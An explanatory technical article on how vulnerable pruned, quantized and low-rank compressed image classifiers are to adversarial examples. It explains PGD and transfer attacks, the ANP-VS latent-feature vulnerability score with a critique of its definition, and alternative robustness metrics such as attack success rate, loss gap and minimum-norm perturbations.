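# Measuring how vulnerable compressed neural networks are to adversarial examples

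## What are compressed networks, and how are they attacked?

A compressed neural network is a smaller version of a trained network. Engineers make one by removing some of its weights or storing them with fewer bits, usually because the original does not fit on the device that has to run it. A microcontroller, the small chip inside a sensor or household appliance, often has only a few hundred kilobytes of memory (Abushahla, Varam and colleagues, 2025, *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers*). A network with a million 32-bit weights takes up four megabytes.

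An attacker can make a compressed network, like the network it came from, misclassify an input by changing the input slightly, even when a person would not notice the change. Researchers disagree about whether compression makes networks more or less vulnerable to these attacks. In *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023) reviewed the experiments and found conflicting results, partly because different groups had used different attacks.

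Most of this work concerns image classifiers. An image enters the network as a list of numbers, one for each colour at each pixel. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the result (its activation) to the next layer. The last layer gives one score per class, and the highest score is the prediction. Convolutional networks are the usual kind for images, and their weights sit in small grids, called filters, that slide across the image. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class. The network before compression is called the dense network.

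### Pruning, quantization and low-rank factorization

Pruning removes weights from a network. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, write it as a search for a mask, a list of zeros and ones that multiplies the network's *p* parameters and sets some of them to zero. At sparsity *s* the mask can keep at most *p*(1 − *s*) parameters, and the goal is to find the mask with the lowest training loss. There are far too many masks to try them all, so practical methods use shortcuts, the simplest of which is to drop the weights closest to zero. For example, a unit with weights 0.8, −0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, pruned to 50% sparsity, keeps 0.8 and 0.5. If all four inputs equal 1, its weighted sum changes from 1.37 to 1.30.

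Unstructured pruning removes individual weights. This leaves zeros scattered through the weight matrices, so the network runs only slightly faster on ordinary hardware. Structured pruning removes whole units or filters, which makes the layer itself smaller. A common method is to add up the absolute values of the weights in each filter and remove the filters with the smallest totals. If four filters have totals of 4.1, 0.6, 3.2 and 2.7, pruning the layer to 25% sparsity removes the second one.

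Engineers can prune a network before, during or after training. *Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, 2021) examines the method of pruning a trained network, retraining what is left to recover the lost accuracy, and repeating both steps. Such methods can remove 89% of the weights, or 84% of the filters, from a ResNet56 (a 56-layer convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

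Quantization keeps every weight but stores it more coarsely. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, give the standard scheme. In its symmetric form, with *b* bits and a step size *s*, it is

$$x_{\text{int}} = \text{clamp}\big(\text{round}(x/s);\ -2^{b-1},\ 2^{b-1}-1\big), \qquad \hat{x} = s \cdot x_{\text{int}}$$

The device stores the integer, and multiplying it by the step *s* gives an approximation of the original number. For example, with 8 bits and a step of 0.01, a weight of 0.437 is stored as 44 and becomes 0.44 when converted back. With 4 bits there are only 16 integers, so covering a similar range needs a step of about 0.18. The same weight is then stored as 2 and becomes 0.36. Numbers outside the range are clipped to the nearest available value, so with 8 bits and a step of 0.01, a weight of 1.5 becomes 1.27.

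The same scheme applies to activations. Weights are fixed once training ends, but activations depend on the input, so the engineer usually has to run a sample of images through the network to find a sensible range. Between 500 and 1,000 unlabelled images are normally enough. Quantization after training needs little more than that. Quantization during training simulates the rounding while the weights are still changing, so that they can adapt to it. This takes more work and helps mainly at low bit widths.

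Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts memory by a factor of four, often with almost no loss of accuracy. When Nagel and colleagues quantized a trained ResNet50 to 8-bit weights and activations, its accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, fell from 76.07% to 75.87%. With 4-bit weights, it still reached 75.15%. But plain 8-bit quantization reduced the accuracy of MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, from 71.72% to 0.12%. Its accuracy recovered to 70.92% only after they rescaled its layers to even out the range of the weights.

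Low-rank factorization replaces a layer's weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones. If the original matrix *A* has *m* rows and *n* columns, the compressed layer stores *U* (*m* by *r*) and *V* (*r* by *n*), where *r* is much smaller than *m* and *n*. For example, a 512-by-512 matrix holds 262,144 weights, while the two factors at *r* = 32 hold 32,768, an eighth as many. The usual tool is singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple components ordered by size. Compression keeps only the largest components, as *Frugal Machine Learning for Energy-efficient, and Resource-aware Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes.

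### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Let *x* be an image with correct class *y*. An adversarial example is an image *x* + *δ* that the network assigns to some class other than *y*, where the perturbation *δ* stays within a fixed budget. Without a budget, replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog would count as an adversarial example. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the standard public leaderboard for robustness to adversarial examples, uses budgets small enough that the correct class should not change.

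The budget, epsilon, limits the size of the perturbation, which can be measured with different norms. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The l2 norm is the ordinary length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For CIFAR-10, RobustBench uses an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and an l2 budget of 0.5.

Computers store each colour value in a picture as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move every colour value of every pixel up or down by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the full range. With an l2 budget, the attacker can instead spread the change across the image or concentrate it. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, or 3,072 numbers. An l2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of about 2.3 levels to all of them, or of about 127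 levels to just one. Because the two budgets are not interchangeable, an adversarial accuracy means very little unless it is reported with its norm and epsilon.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation, based on a single weighted sum, of why such small changes can do damage. If each of *n* inputs changes by epsilon in the direction that increases the sum, the sum grows by epsilon × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight size of 0.1 and a budget of 8/255, the sum grows by about 9.6. The increase is this large because every change pushes the sum in the same direction, even though no input moves by more than about 3% of its range.

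### Projected gradient descent

The attacker still has to find the perturbation. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) put at the centre of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the benchmark attack. Each iteration applies the rule

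$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

where *θ* stands for the network's weights, *L* for the loss and *α* for the step size.

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Training uses gradients to change the weights; here the weights stay put, and the gradient gives the direction in which each colour value would raise the loss.
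3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every colour value by *α* in that direction.
4. Project the result back into the budget (the Π in the formula). For l-infinity this means clipping any value that has strayed more than epsilon from the original. Values also have to stay between 0 and 255.
5. Repeat from the second step for a set number of iterations.

Suppose a colour value starts at 100, with a budget of 8 levels and a step of 2. If the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 107, then to 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. Under an l2 budget, the projection instead shortens the whole perturbation until it fits. The older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size epsilon.

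The loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and a single run may end on a low one. Attackers therefore restart PGD from several random points and count an image as broken if any run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but AutoAttack, a later set of four attacks, typically does improve on PGD. In the Mądry group's tests on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 20 restarts reduced the accuracy of a network trained to resist attack to 90.4%, from 93.2% under a single 40-step run.

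### White-box and black-box attacks

PGD uses the network's weights to compute the gradient, so it is a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the network. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, acknowledges in its taxonomy of attacks that this is a very strong assumption, but justifies it as a way to test against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the target's weights and must work in one of two ways.

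An attacker who can send inputs to the network and see its outputs can mount a query attack. If the network returns its class scores, the attacker can make small changes to the image and estimate the gradient from how the scores change. If it returns only the predicted label, the attacker can move the image along the boundary between two classes in small steps, keeping those that leave it misclassified. Recent methods of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST.

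In its simplest form, a transfer attack needs no queries. The attacker trains or obtains a substitute network, runs PGD on it, and tries the resulting images on the target. This works because separately trained networks often make the same mistakes, but its success depends heavily on the substitute, as Mądry and colleagues found with a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attack. The network classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly. Seven steps of PGD on its own gradients reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. Images made on an independently trained copy reduced it to 64.2%. Images made on a copy trained only on ordinary data left it at 86.0%, so that test alone would have made the network seem almost immune.

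### Clean accuracy, adversarial accuracy and adversarial training

Those percentages are of two kinds. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy (many papers call it robust accuracy) is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Suppose a network gets 940 of 1,000 images right and an attack then breaks 400 of those. Its clean accuracy is 94% and its adversarial accuracy is 54%, since the 60 images it got wrong to begin with still count against it. (Attack success rate, a related measure, leaves those 60 out.)

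Adversarial accuracy is ideally the share of images on which no perturbation within the budget succeeds. Computing that exactly is generally intractable, so researchers run an attack and count the images on which it fails. Croce and colleagues stress that the result is only an upper bound. A stronger attack can only lower it, and a weak or badly tuned attack makes any network look robust.

The main defence is adversarial training, which attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to classify the attacked images correctly. Mądry and colleagues state it as a min-max problem:

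$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation that raises the loss most, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images. Every update needs a new round of PGD, so adversarial training takes several times more computation than ordinary training.

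Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% clean accuracy would have reached 95.2% with normal training, and its accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was still only 45.8%. Results have since improved, but adversarially trained models still lose clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with normally trained ones. For the 41 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 with a published baseline for the same architecture, the average loss was 7.9 percentage points. These gaps are approximate because the baselines come from published figures rather than new training runs. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at that budget reached 93.6% clean and 75.28% adversarial accuracy.

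A network's size also affects whether it can be trained to resist attacks. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks learned nothing useful and gave the same answer for every image, although normal training worked well on them. This raises the question of how removing most of a large network affects its robustness.

### Why clean accuracy usually decides

Few people check how robust compressed networks are to adversarial examples. Compression is meant to provide the same service on cheaper hardware, so the natural test is accuracy on the usual test set. *Deep Compression* (2015) set the pattern for later work by pruning and quantizing a network to 3% of its original size with no loss of accuracy. This criterion is often part of the compression method. Abushahla and colleagues define quantization as finding the network with the lowest test loss that fits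 a storage limit. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) chooses the smallest rank for each layer that reduces accuracy by less than 1%. Clean accuracy also takes less computation to measure. It requires one pass through the network per image, while a 20-step PGD attack requires 20 forward and 20 backward passes for every restart.

Average accuracy on ordinary test images can hide damage from compression, even without an attacker. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, found that networks with very different numbers of weights had similar overall accuracy but behaved quite differently on a small subset of images, where pruning did most of its damage. Liebenwein and colleagues found that how far they could prune a network before its performance dropped varied a lot with the task. A network that had kept its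 test accuracy could already be much more brittle on noisy or otherwise unfamiliar images.

Adversarial examples are even further from anything in a normal test set. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network in the ordinary way, and it scored 99.2% on clean digits but 6.4% after a single signed gradient step with an l-infinity budget of 0.3. That network would pass a check on clean accuracy, and so would a pruned copy with the same 99.2%, whether the copy scored 2% or 20% under the attack.

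## How is a vulnerability score computed from a network's internal features?

A network's vulnerability score is the average distance that its latent features move when an adversarial image replaces the clean one. Latent features are the outputs of the units and channels between the image and the final class scores. In *ANP VS*, the public code for a pruning method they presented in 2020, Madaan, Shin and Hwang conjecture that distortion of these features is the leading cause of errors on adversarial images. The score measures that distortion with one number for the whole network, whereas adversarial accuracy measures only the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under attack.

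### From one feature to the whole network

Let $z_{lk}$ be the output of feature *k* in layer *l* on a clean image, and $\tilde{z}_{lk}$ its output on the adversarial version of the same image. The vulnerability of that one feature is

$$v(z_{lk}, \tilde{z}_{lk}) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\big|z_{lk} - \tilde{z}_{lk}\big|$$

where the expectation is an average over the images in the data, in practice the test set. The formula takes the absolute value before it averages, so movements in opposite directions do not cancel. A feature that rises by 0.3 on one image and falls by 0.1 on another has a vulnerability of 0.2.

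Two more averages turn these values into a score for the network. The first runs over the $N_l$ features in a layer, and the second over the layers before the logits (the raw class scores that the last layer produces):

$$\bar{v}_l = \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{k=1}^{N_l} v(z_{lk}, \tilde{z}_{lk}), \qquad V = \frac{1}{L-2}\sum_{l=1}^{L-2} \bar{v}_l$$

Suppose a network has two layers before the logits. Under attack, the four features in layer 1 move by 0.2, 0, 0.1 and 0.4 on average, so the layer's average is 0.175. The two features in layer 2 move by 0.3 and 0.1, so its average is 0.2. The network's vulnerability score is the average of 0.175 and 0.2, or 0.1875.

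Averaging layer by layer gives each feature in a narrow layer more weight. In the example, each feature in layer 2 has a weight of one quarter and each feature in layer 1 has a weight of one eighth. A plain average over all six features would be 0.183, which is almost the same, but layer widths vary more in real networks. VGG16, the convolutional network that Madaan and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, has 64 channels in its first layer and 512 in its later ones, so one channel in the first layer counts as much as eight in the later ones.

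The paper somewhat confusingly describes a network's vulnerability as the "sum" of the vulnerabilities of its latent features, although its formula takes an average. The same researchers have also published a version without the division by $N_l$, which sums the features within each layer and averages only across layers. For the small network above, a full sum gives 1.1 and the mixed version gives 0.55. The difference matters for compressed networks because a sum gets smaller when a network has fewer features, even if the remaining ones move as much as before.

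The published scores appear to be averages over channels, not sums. They range from 0.015 to 0.446, and the ordinary, undefended VGG16 scores 0.077 on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack. If this were a sum over the 64 or more channels in a layer, each channel would change by only about 0.001 or less on average, which seems too little for a network that the same attack fools on most images.

Anyone reproducing a score still has to choose whether to add up or average the differences within a channel. A channel in a convolutional layer outputs a grid of values, one for each position in the image. On a 32-by-32 grid, the sum of the differences is 1,024 times larger than their average. The score also depends on whether the values are read before or after the activation function. The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. If an attack moves a unit's weighted sum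 from −0.5 to −0.1, the difference is 0.4 before the ReLU and zero after it.

The score also has no natural scale. A change of 0.19 is large for a feature that normally ranges from 0 to 0.5 but trivial if the range is 0 to 50. Unlike accuracy, which always runs from 0 to 100%, a vulnerability score of 0.19 means little unless it is compared with another network's score, measured in the same way.

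### Running the attack

The formula doesn't specify how to make the adversarial images, so the score depends on the attack used. The instructions in Madaan and colleagues' code use PGD with 40 iterations. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the budget for MNIST is 0.3 and the step size is 0.01. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes), the budget is 0.03, slightly under the usual 8/255, and the step size is 0.007. The evaluator runs each clean image and its adversarial version through the network, records every latent feature both times, and averages the absolute differences as above. The published figures are averages over five independent runs.

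PGD searches for the perturbation that most increases the loss, and moves the features only as a side effect. An attack designed to move the features could presumably move them further within the same budget, so the score does not measure the largest possible distortion. Two attacks could also fool the network on the same number of images while moving its features by different amounts, because many different feature changes can lead to a wrong prediction.

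The average covers every image, whether or not the attack succeeds on it. Suppose a feature moves by 0.1 on the half of the images where the attack fails and by 0.3 on the half where it succeeds. Its vulnerability is 0.2, the same as that of a feature that moves by 0.2 on every image. The two features get the same score, although the first looks much more closely tied to the errors.

### White-box and black-box scores

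Madaan and colleagues report two scores for each network, which use the formula above and differ only in the source of the adversarial images. For the white-box score, PGD uses the gradients of the network under test. For the black-box score, PGD uses another network's gradients, and the evaluator feeds the resulting images to the network under test. In this transfer attack, the evaluator records the tested network's features as well as its predictions.

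Black-box scores allow a cleaner comparison in one respect. When a single source network supplies the images, every target receives the same ones, so a difference between two scores comes from the targets. White-box scores compare networks on different images, since each network gets perturbations made for it. A network can then get a low white-box score either because its features are stable or because its gradients kept PGD from finding effective perturbations.

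That advantage disappears if the source network changes from one target to the next, as it does in the published results. To test a network made with their method, Madaan and colleagues tell users to adversarially train a separate network and generate the black-box images on it. Their paper does the same for the other adversarially trained models, but it uses images made on an ordinarily trained network for the models with ordinary training. Black-box scores can therefore be compared only within each group.

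The choice of source can have a large effect, as it did in the Mądry group's transfer attacks. Those tests measured accuracy, and vulnerability scores may not shift by the same proportion. But on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary network has a black-box score of 0.065 and an adversarially trained one has 0.047, some of the gap may come from differences in the images used. Measuring how much would require running both networks on the same set.

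### Why movement inside the network should matter

Latent features are worth examining because each layer in a plain network receives only the output of the layer before it. If a layer's features are the same for the clean and the adversarial image, every later layer also produces the same output for both, and the prediction cannot change. An attack can therefore succeed only if some of its perturbation gets through every layer.

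This applies to the networks that Madaan and colleagues tested, which are both simple chains of layers. It needs more care with residual networks such as ResNet56, which contain shortcuts that carry a signal past one or more layers. A perturbation can pass through the shortcut, so a layer inside the bypassed block may show no distortion even though the attack succeeds. In such a network, distortion is best measured after the shortcut rejoins the main path.

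Complete damping is also rare. A layer usually reduces the perturbation without removing it, and the later weights determine whether the remainder grows. If a feature moves by 0.01 and the next layer multiplies that change by 100, the result is a change of 1. Small distortion in one layer makes an error less likely only if later layers do not amplify it again.

The score also differs from the argument in that it averages distortion over all layers, whereas the argument requires zero distortion in only one. For example, a two-layer network with layer distortions of 0.4 and 0 scores 0.2, even though the attack cannot change any of its predictions. Another two-layer network with distortions of 0.1 and 0.1 scores 0.1, but the attack may well succeed on some images. The score therefore ranks the first network as more vulnerable. Reporting each layer's distortion separately would show the difference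 and would require no extra computation, because the evaluator already has to compute those values for the score.

### What the score leaves out

Even in the last layer before the logits, where no later layer can amplify or damp anything, the size of a movement does not determine whether the prediction changes. Consider layer 2 of the small network, whose features move by 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose the network has only two classes, cat and dog, and that the cat score minus the dog score is

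$$g = 2z_1 - z_2$$

plus a constant. The network answers "cat" whenever *g* is positive. If the attack lowers $z_1$ by 0.3 and raises $z_2$ by 0.1, *g* falls by 0.7. If it moves both features the other way, *g* rises by 0.7 and the network becomes more confident that it sees a cat. The layer's distortion is 0.2 in both cases, because the absolute value discards the direction of the movement.

A fall of 0.7 changes the classification only if *g* started below 0.7. An image with a gap of 0.5 crosses the decision boundary, where the two classes tie, and is classified as a dog, while an image with a gap of 2 is still classified as a cat. Two networks with the same distortion can therefore have very different adversarial accuracies if one normally places images much farther from the boundary than the other.

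The vulnerability score also doesn't use the correct label, which PGD needs only to compute the loss. If the network already mistakes a dog for a cat, the attack may move its internal features a long way without causing a new error, and the score still includes that movement in full.

One can put the missing pieces back. For a last layer with weight vectors $w_a$ and $w_b$ for two classes, the gap between their scores cannot change by more than

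$$\max_k |w_{a,k} - w_{b,k}| \times \sum_k |z_k - \tilde{z}_k|$$

In the example, the largest weight difference is 2 and the features move by 0.4 in total, so *g* can change by at most 0.8. An image whose gap exceeds 0.8 is therefore safe from any perturbation that moves the features by 0.4 or less. But using this bound requires the weights and each image's starting gap, which the vulnerability score doesn't include. The score also doesn't measure how far a stronger attack might move the features.

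The score measures how much an adversarial example changes the network's internal features. Madaan and colleagues conjecture that this change predicts errors, which has to be tested empirically.

### Using the score as a training penalty

Madaan and colleagues did not design the score only as a yardstick. They add it to the loss during training, under the name vulnerability suppression loss, so that the network learns to keep its features still under attack. They combine this with pruning, in a method called Adversarial Neural Pruning with Vulnerability Suppression (ANP-VS). In outline, and leaving out a term that controls how many units survive, training looks for weights *θ* and a pruning mask *M* that solve

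$$\min_{\theta,\,M}\ L_{\text{adv}}(\theta, M) + \lambda\, V(\theta, M)$$

The first term is the loss on adversarial images, as in adversarial training. The second is the vulnerability penalty, and *λ* sets its weight.

The mask has an on/off switch for each unit or channel. Each switch is on with some probability, which training adjusts along with the weights. The method starts with a prior that each switch is probably off, so a unit keeps a high probability only if the loss gets noticeably worse without it. After training, units whose switches are almost always off can be removed, which makes this a form of structured pruning.

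Earlier Bayesian pruning of this kind normally evaluates units by the loss on clean images. ANP-VS evaluates them by the loss on adversarial images plus the penalty. A unit that helps on clean images but passes perturbations on to the next layer can then increase this total more than it reduces it. Plain magnitude pruning can't detect such units because it uses only the size of the weights.

Madaan and colleagues first train a base network in the ordinary way, then run ANP-VS for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), with 10 steps of PGD per image on the CIFAR datasets and 20 on MNIST. ANP-VS can keep a feature that changes a lot under attack if the network needs it to classify attacked images correctly, so it does not simply rank the features by vulnerability and remove the worst ones. *Distortion diminishing with vulnerability filters pruning* describes a method that links pruning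 to vulnerability more directly. It computes each filter's vulnerability from the distortion of its latent features and bases its pruning on those values.

The penalty's own contribution to ANP-VS is not entirely clear. Its weight, *λ*, is 0.001 for MNIST, 0.0001 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for CIFAR-100. The finished CIFAR-10 network has a score of 0.019, so if the penalty used the averaged score, it would add about 0.000002 to the loss. The classification loss would be more than 100,000 times larger, so the penalty could hardly affect training. Perhaps the training code penalizes something bigger, such as the undivided sum. VGG16's convolutional layers produce more than 270,000 activation values for a CIFAR image, so a sum over all of them would be large enough to matter. If the code does penalize the average, most of the fall in the score must come from the pruning and the adversarial training.

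### Grading a network on what it was trained to reduce

ANP-VS has the lowest vulnerability score of the eight models in each of the paper's three tables, but it is also the only one whose training loss includes that score. A low score therefore shows that the optimization worked. It is much weaker evidence that the network resists attack, because training can lower the score without making the predictions more robust, for example by shrinking the features and enlarging the weights that follow them.

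The vulnerability score is more informative for networks that were not trained to reduce it. If an adversarially trained network has less distortion than an ordinary one, that is a finding about adversarial training, because its loss has no term for latent features. ANP-VS is trained to reduce the score, so it needs separate evidence. The natural choice is adversarial accuracy under white-box attack, where ANP-VS also leads in all three tables.

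Adversarial accuracy is not a fully independent test either, because ANP-VS is both trained and tested with PGD. The test uses the same budget and step size as training, with two to four times as many iterations. Still, adversarial accuracy counts the actual errors an attacker wants to cause, and researchers can check it with a stronger attack. Weaknesses in how researchers test their own methods are common enough in this field that Piras and colleagues re-evaluated existing adversarial pruning methods on a shared benchmark.

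### Do removed units stay in the average?

The formula also doesn't specify how to count the removed units in a pruned network. A removed unit outputs zero for both the clean and the adversarial image, so its distortion is zero. An evaluator can include that zero in the layer average or divide only by the number of remaining units.

In the small network above, suppose the layer 1 feature with a difference of 0 has that value because pruning removed it. Counting it in the average gives a score of 0.175 for the layer and 0.1875 for the network, as before. Leaving it out raises these to 0.233 and 0.217. ANP-VS reaches a sparsity of about 77% on CIFAR-10. If every layer lost that share of its features, the choice could change the score by a factor of about four.

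The public code's documentation does not settle which of the two conventions the published scores use. Its evaluation commands select a type of vulnerability called "expected" without explaining the term or listing the alternatives. The authors argue that pruning helps because sparsity sets the vulnerability of some features to zero and so reduces the network's vulnerability, which suggests that the scores include the zeros. Their histograms of first-layer distortion also count the zeros. Neither piece of evidence is conclusive, since removing features that move more than average would lower the score under both conventions.

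## What other scores are used, and what does each one measure?

Most other robustness measures don't use the network's internal features. They count errors, track the loss, or measure how much an image has to change before the prediction changes. Because they measure different things, they can rank the same two networks in opposite orders.

### Accuracy drop, attack success rate and accuracy ratio

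Let *A* be a network's clean accuracy and $A_{\text{adv}}$ its adversarial accuracy under a stated attack and budget. Researchers combine the two in several ways:

$$\text{drop} = A - A_{\text{adv}}, \qquad \text{success rate} = \frac{A - A_{\text{adv}}}{A}, \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{adv}}}{A}$$

The accuracy drop is the number of percentage points by which the attack lowers accuracy over the whole test set. The attack success rate is the fraction of correctly classified images that the attack causes the network to misclassify. The ratio is the fraction of those images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. It always equals one minus the success rate, so reporting both adds no information.

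Suppose a dense network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly without an attack and 45 under attack, while a compressed version classifies 60 correctly without an attack and 40 under attack. The last column shows a network that gives the same answer for every image, tested on images from ten equally common classes.

| | Dense | Compressed | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 60% | 10% |
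| Adversarial accuracy | 45% | 40% | 10% |
| Accuracy drop | 45 points | 20 points | 0 points |
| Attack success rate | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| Accuracy ratio | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The compressed network is less vulnerable than the dense one as measured by the drop, the success rate and the ratio. However, the dense network classifies more images correctly both with and without the attack.

The attack success rate can fall after compression even if no image becomes harder to attack. The dense network classifies 90 images correctly, and the attack breaks 45 of them. If compression causes ordinary mistakes on 25 of those 45 images and on 5 of the other 45, the compressed network classifies 60 images correctly, and the attack breaks 20 of them. The success rate falls from 50% to 33% because the compressed network already misclassifies many of the images that were easy to attack. On the 60 images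 that both networks classify correctly, the attack breaks 20 in each case. Comparing success rates on these shared images removes the misleading difference, but it leaves out the 30 images that only the dense network classifies correctly.

No perturbation can change the prediction of a network that always gives the same answer, so attacks on it have a success rate of zero. If the answer is constant because pruning has removed all the network's weights, its internal features don't change either, and its vulnerability score is also zero. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) uses such a classifier as an example of a model that is perfectly robust and useless. Training can also produce one, as it did when Mądry's group trained very small networks against PGD. This is the clearest reason to report clean accuracy alongside any measure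 of vulnerability.

The ratio is still useful when it changes in the opposite direction to this bias. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, report it alongside adversarial accuracy to show that lower clean accuracy does not explain their results. If clean accuracy and the ratio both fall, attacks are causing errors on a larger share of the images that the network still classifies correctly without an attack.

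*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) defines adversarial vulnerability as the probability that some perturbation within the budget changes the network's prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct. Despite its name, this measure does not involve latent features. It is at least as large as the accuracy drop because it also counts switches from one wrong class to another. In the example, it is between 45% and 55% for the dense network and between 20% and 60% for the compressed one, which has 40 misclassified images that might also switch. It could therefore reverse the accuracy drop's ranking of the two networks.

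All these numbers depend on where the adversarial images come from. Carlini (2019) objected in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* that DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, tested each defence with images made on undefended models. A low attack success rate in such a test may only mean that the images were made for a different network.

### The gap between adversarial and clean loss

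Accuracy changes only when an image crosses a decision boundary. The loss also registers smaller changes in confidence. Barsbey and colleagues define the adversarial robustness gap as the average loss under attack minus the average clean loss:

$$\Delta^{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

A larger gap doesn't always mean more errors, because the gap is measured in units of the loss. For most classifiers, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. If an attack on a two-class network lowers that probability from 90% to 60%, the loss rises by 0.41 and the prediction stays right. If it lowers the probability from 55% to 45%, the loss rises by only 0.20, but the prediction becomes wrong.

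The loss gap also depends on how confident the network is. Suppose an attack lowers the correct class's score minus the wrong class's score from 2 to −1, which raises the loss by 1.19. Multiplying all the network's class scores by 10 changes no predictions, but the same attack now raises the loss by 10. Compression can change the scale of the scores, so a difference in loss gap between a dense network and its compressed version may partly reflect a difference in confidence.

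For small budgets, the gap has a convenient approximation. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that, to first order, an l-infinity attack raises the loss on an image by

$$\epsilon \times \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

This score uses the weighted-sum argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, with gradients in place of weights. Computing it requires one backward pass and no attack. In experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, average gradient size closely tracked adversarial vulnerability. They also found that continuing to train a network after its training loss had reached its minimum could improve test accuracy but severely damage robustness. The approximation fails for larger perturbation budgets if the loss curves sharply, and for any network whose gradients are misleading.

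### The smallest perturbation that changes the prediction

Instead of fixing a budget and counting errors, one can ask how large a perturbation each image needs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define the robustness of a classifier $\hat{k}$ as

$$\Delta(x) = \min_{r} \|r\|_2 \ \text{ subject to } \ \hat{k}(x+r) \ne \hat{k}(x), \qquad \rho = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\Delta(x)}{\|x\|_2}\right]$$

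Dividing by the length of the image makes *ρ* a unitless fraction. A value of 0.023 means that, on average, a change of 2.3% of the image's length is enough to change the network's prediction.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction is the distance to the boundary, which equals the score gap divided by the length of the weight vector. If the gap is 0.5 and the weight vector has length 2, the distance is 0.25. Neural networks are not linear, so the DeepFool attack approximates the network by a linear one around the current image, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the prediction changes. Because the method is greedy, it is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

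A less accurate network can score better on this measure. Of the two CIFAR-10 networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested, the one with an error rate of 22.6% scored 0.030, and the one with 11.5% scored 0.023. The choice of attack can also reverse the ranking. On ImageNet, DeepFool gave 0.0027 for CaffeNet and 0.0019 for GoogLeNet, so CaffeNet looked more robust. The fast gradient sign method gave scores more than ten times as large, 0.035 for CaffeNet and 0.047 for GoogLeNet, so GoogLeNet looked more robust. DeepFool's figures are closer to the true minimum, because the smallest perturbation that fools a network cannot be larger than any other that fools it.

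Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, offer a method that works for several norms, including l2 and l-infinity. It looks for

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \ \text{ subject to } \ f_y(x+\delta) - \max_{j \ne y} f_j(x+\delta) < 0$$

where $f_y$ is the score of the correct class. The attack adjusts its own budget as it goes. It first estimates the distance to the boundary from the score gap and its gradient, then takes a gradient step within that distance. Once it finds a misclassified image, it reduces the budget slightly and tries again. If the image slips back to the correct side, it raises the budget a little. These adjustments shrink with each iteration, and the attack keeps the smallest perturbation that worked. It can still settle on a local minimum and miss a smaller perturbation elsewhere. A later version,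 described in *HO-FMN* (2024), optimizes the attack's settings and starts with no limit on the perturbation, so that it can explore more freely at first.
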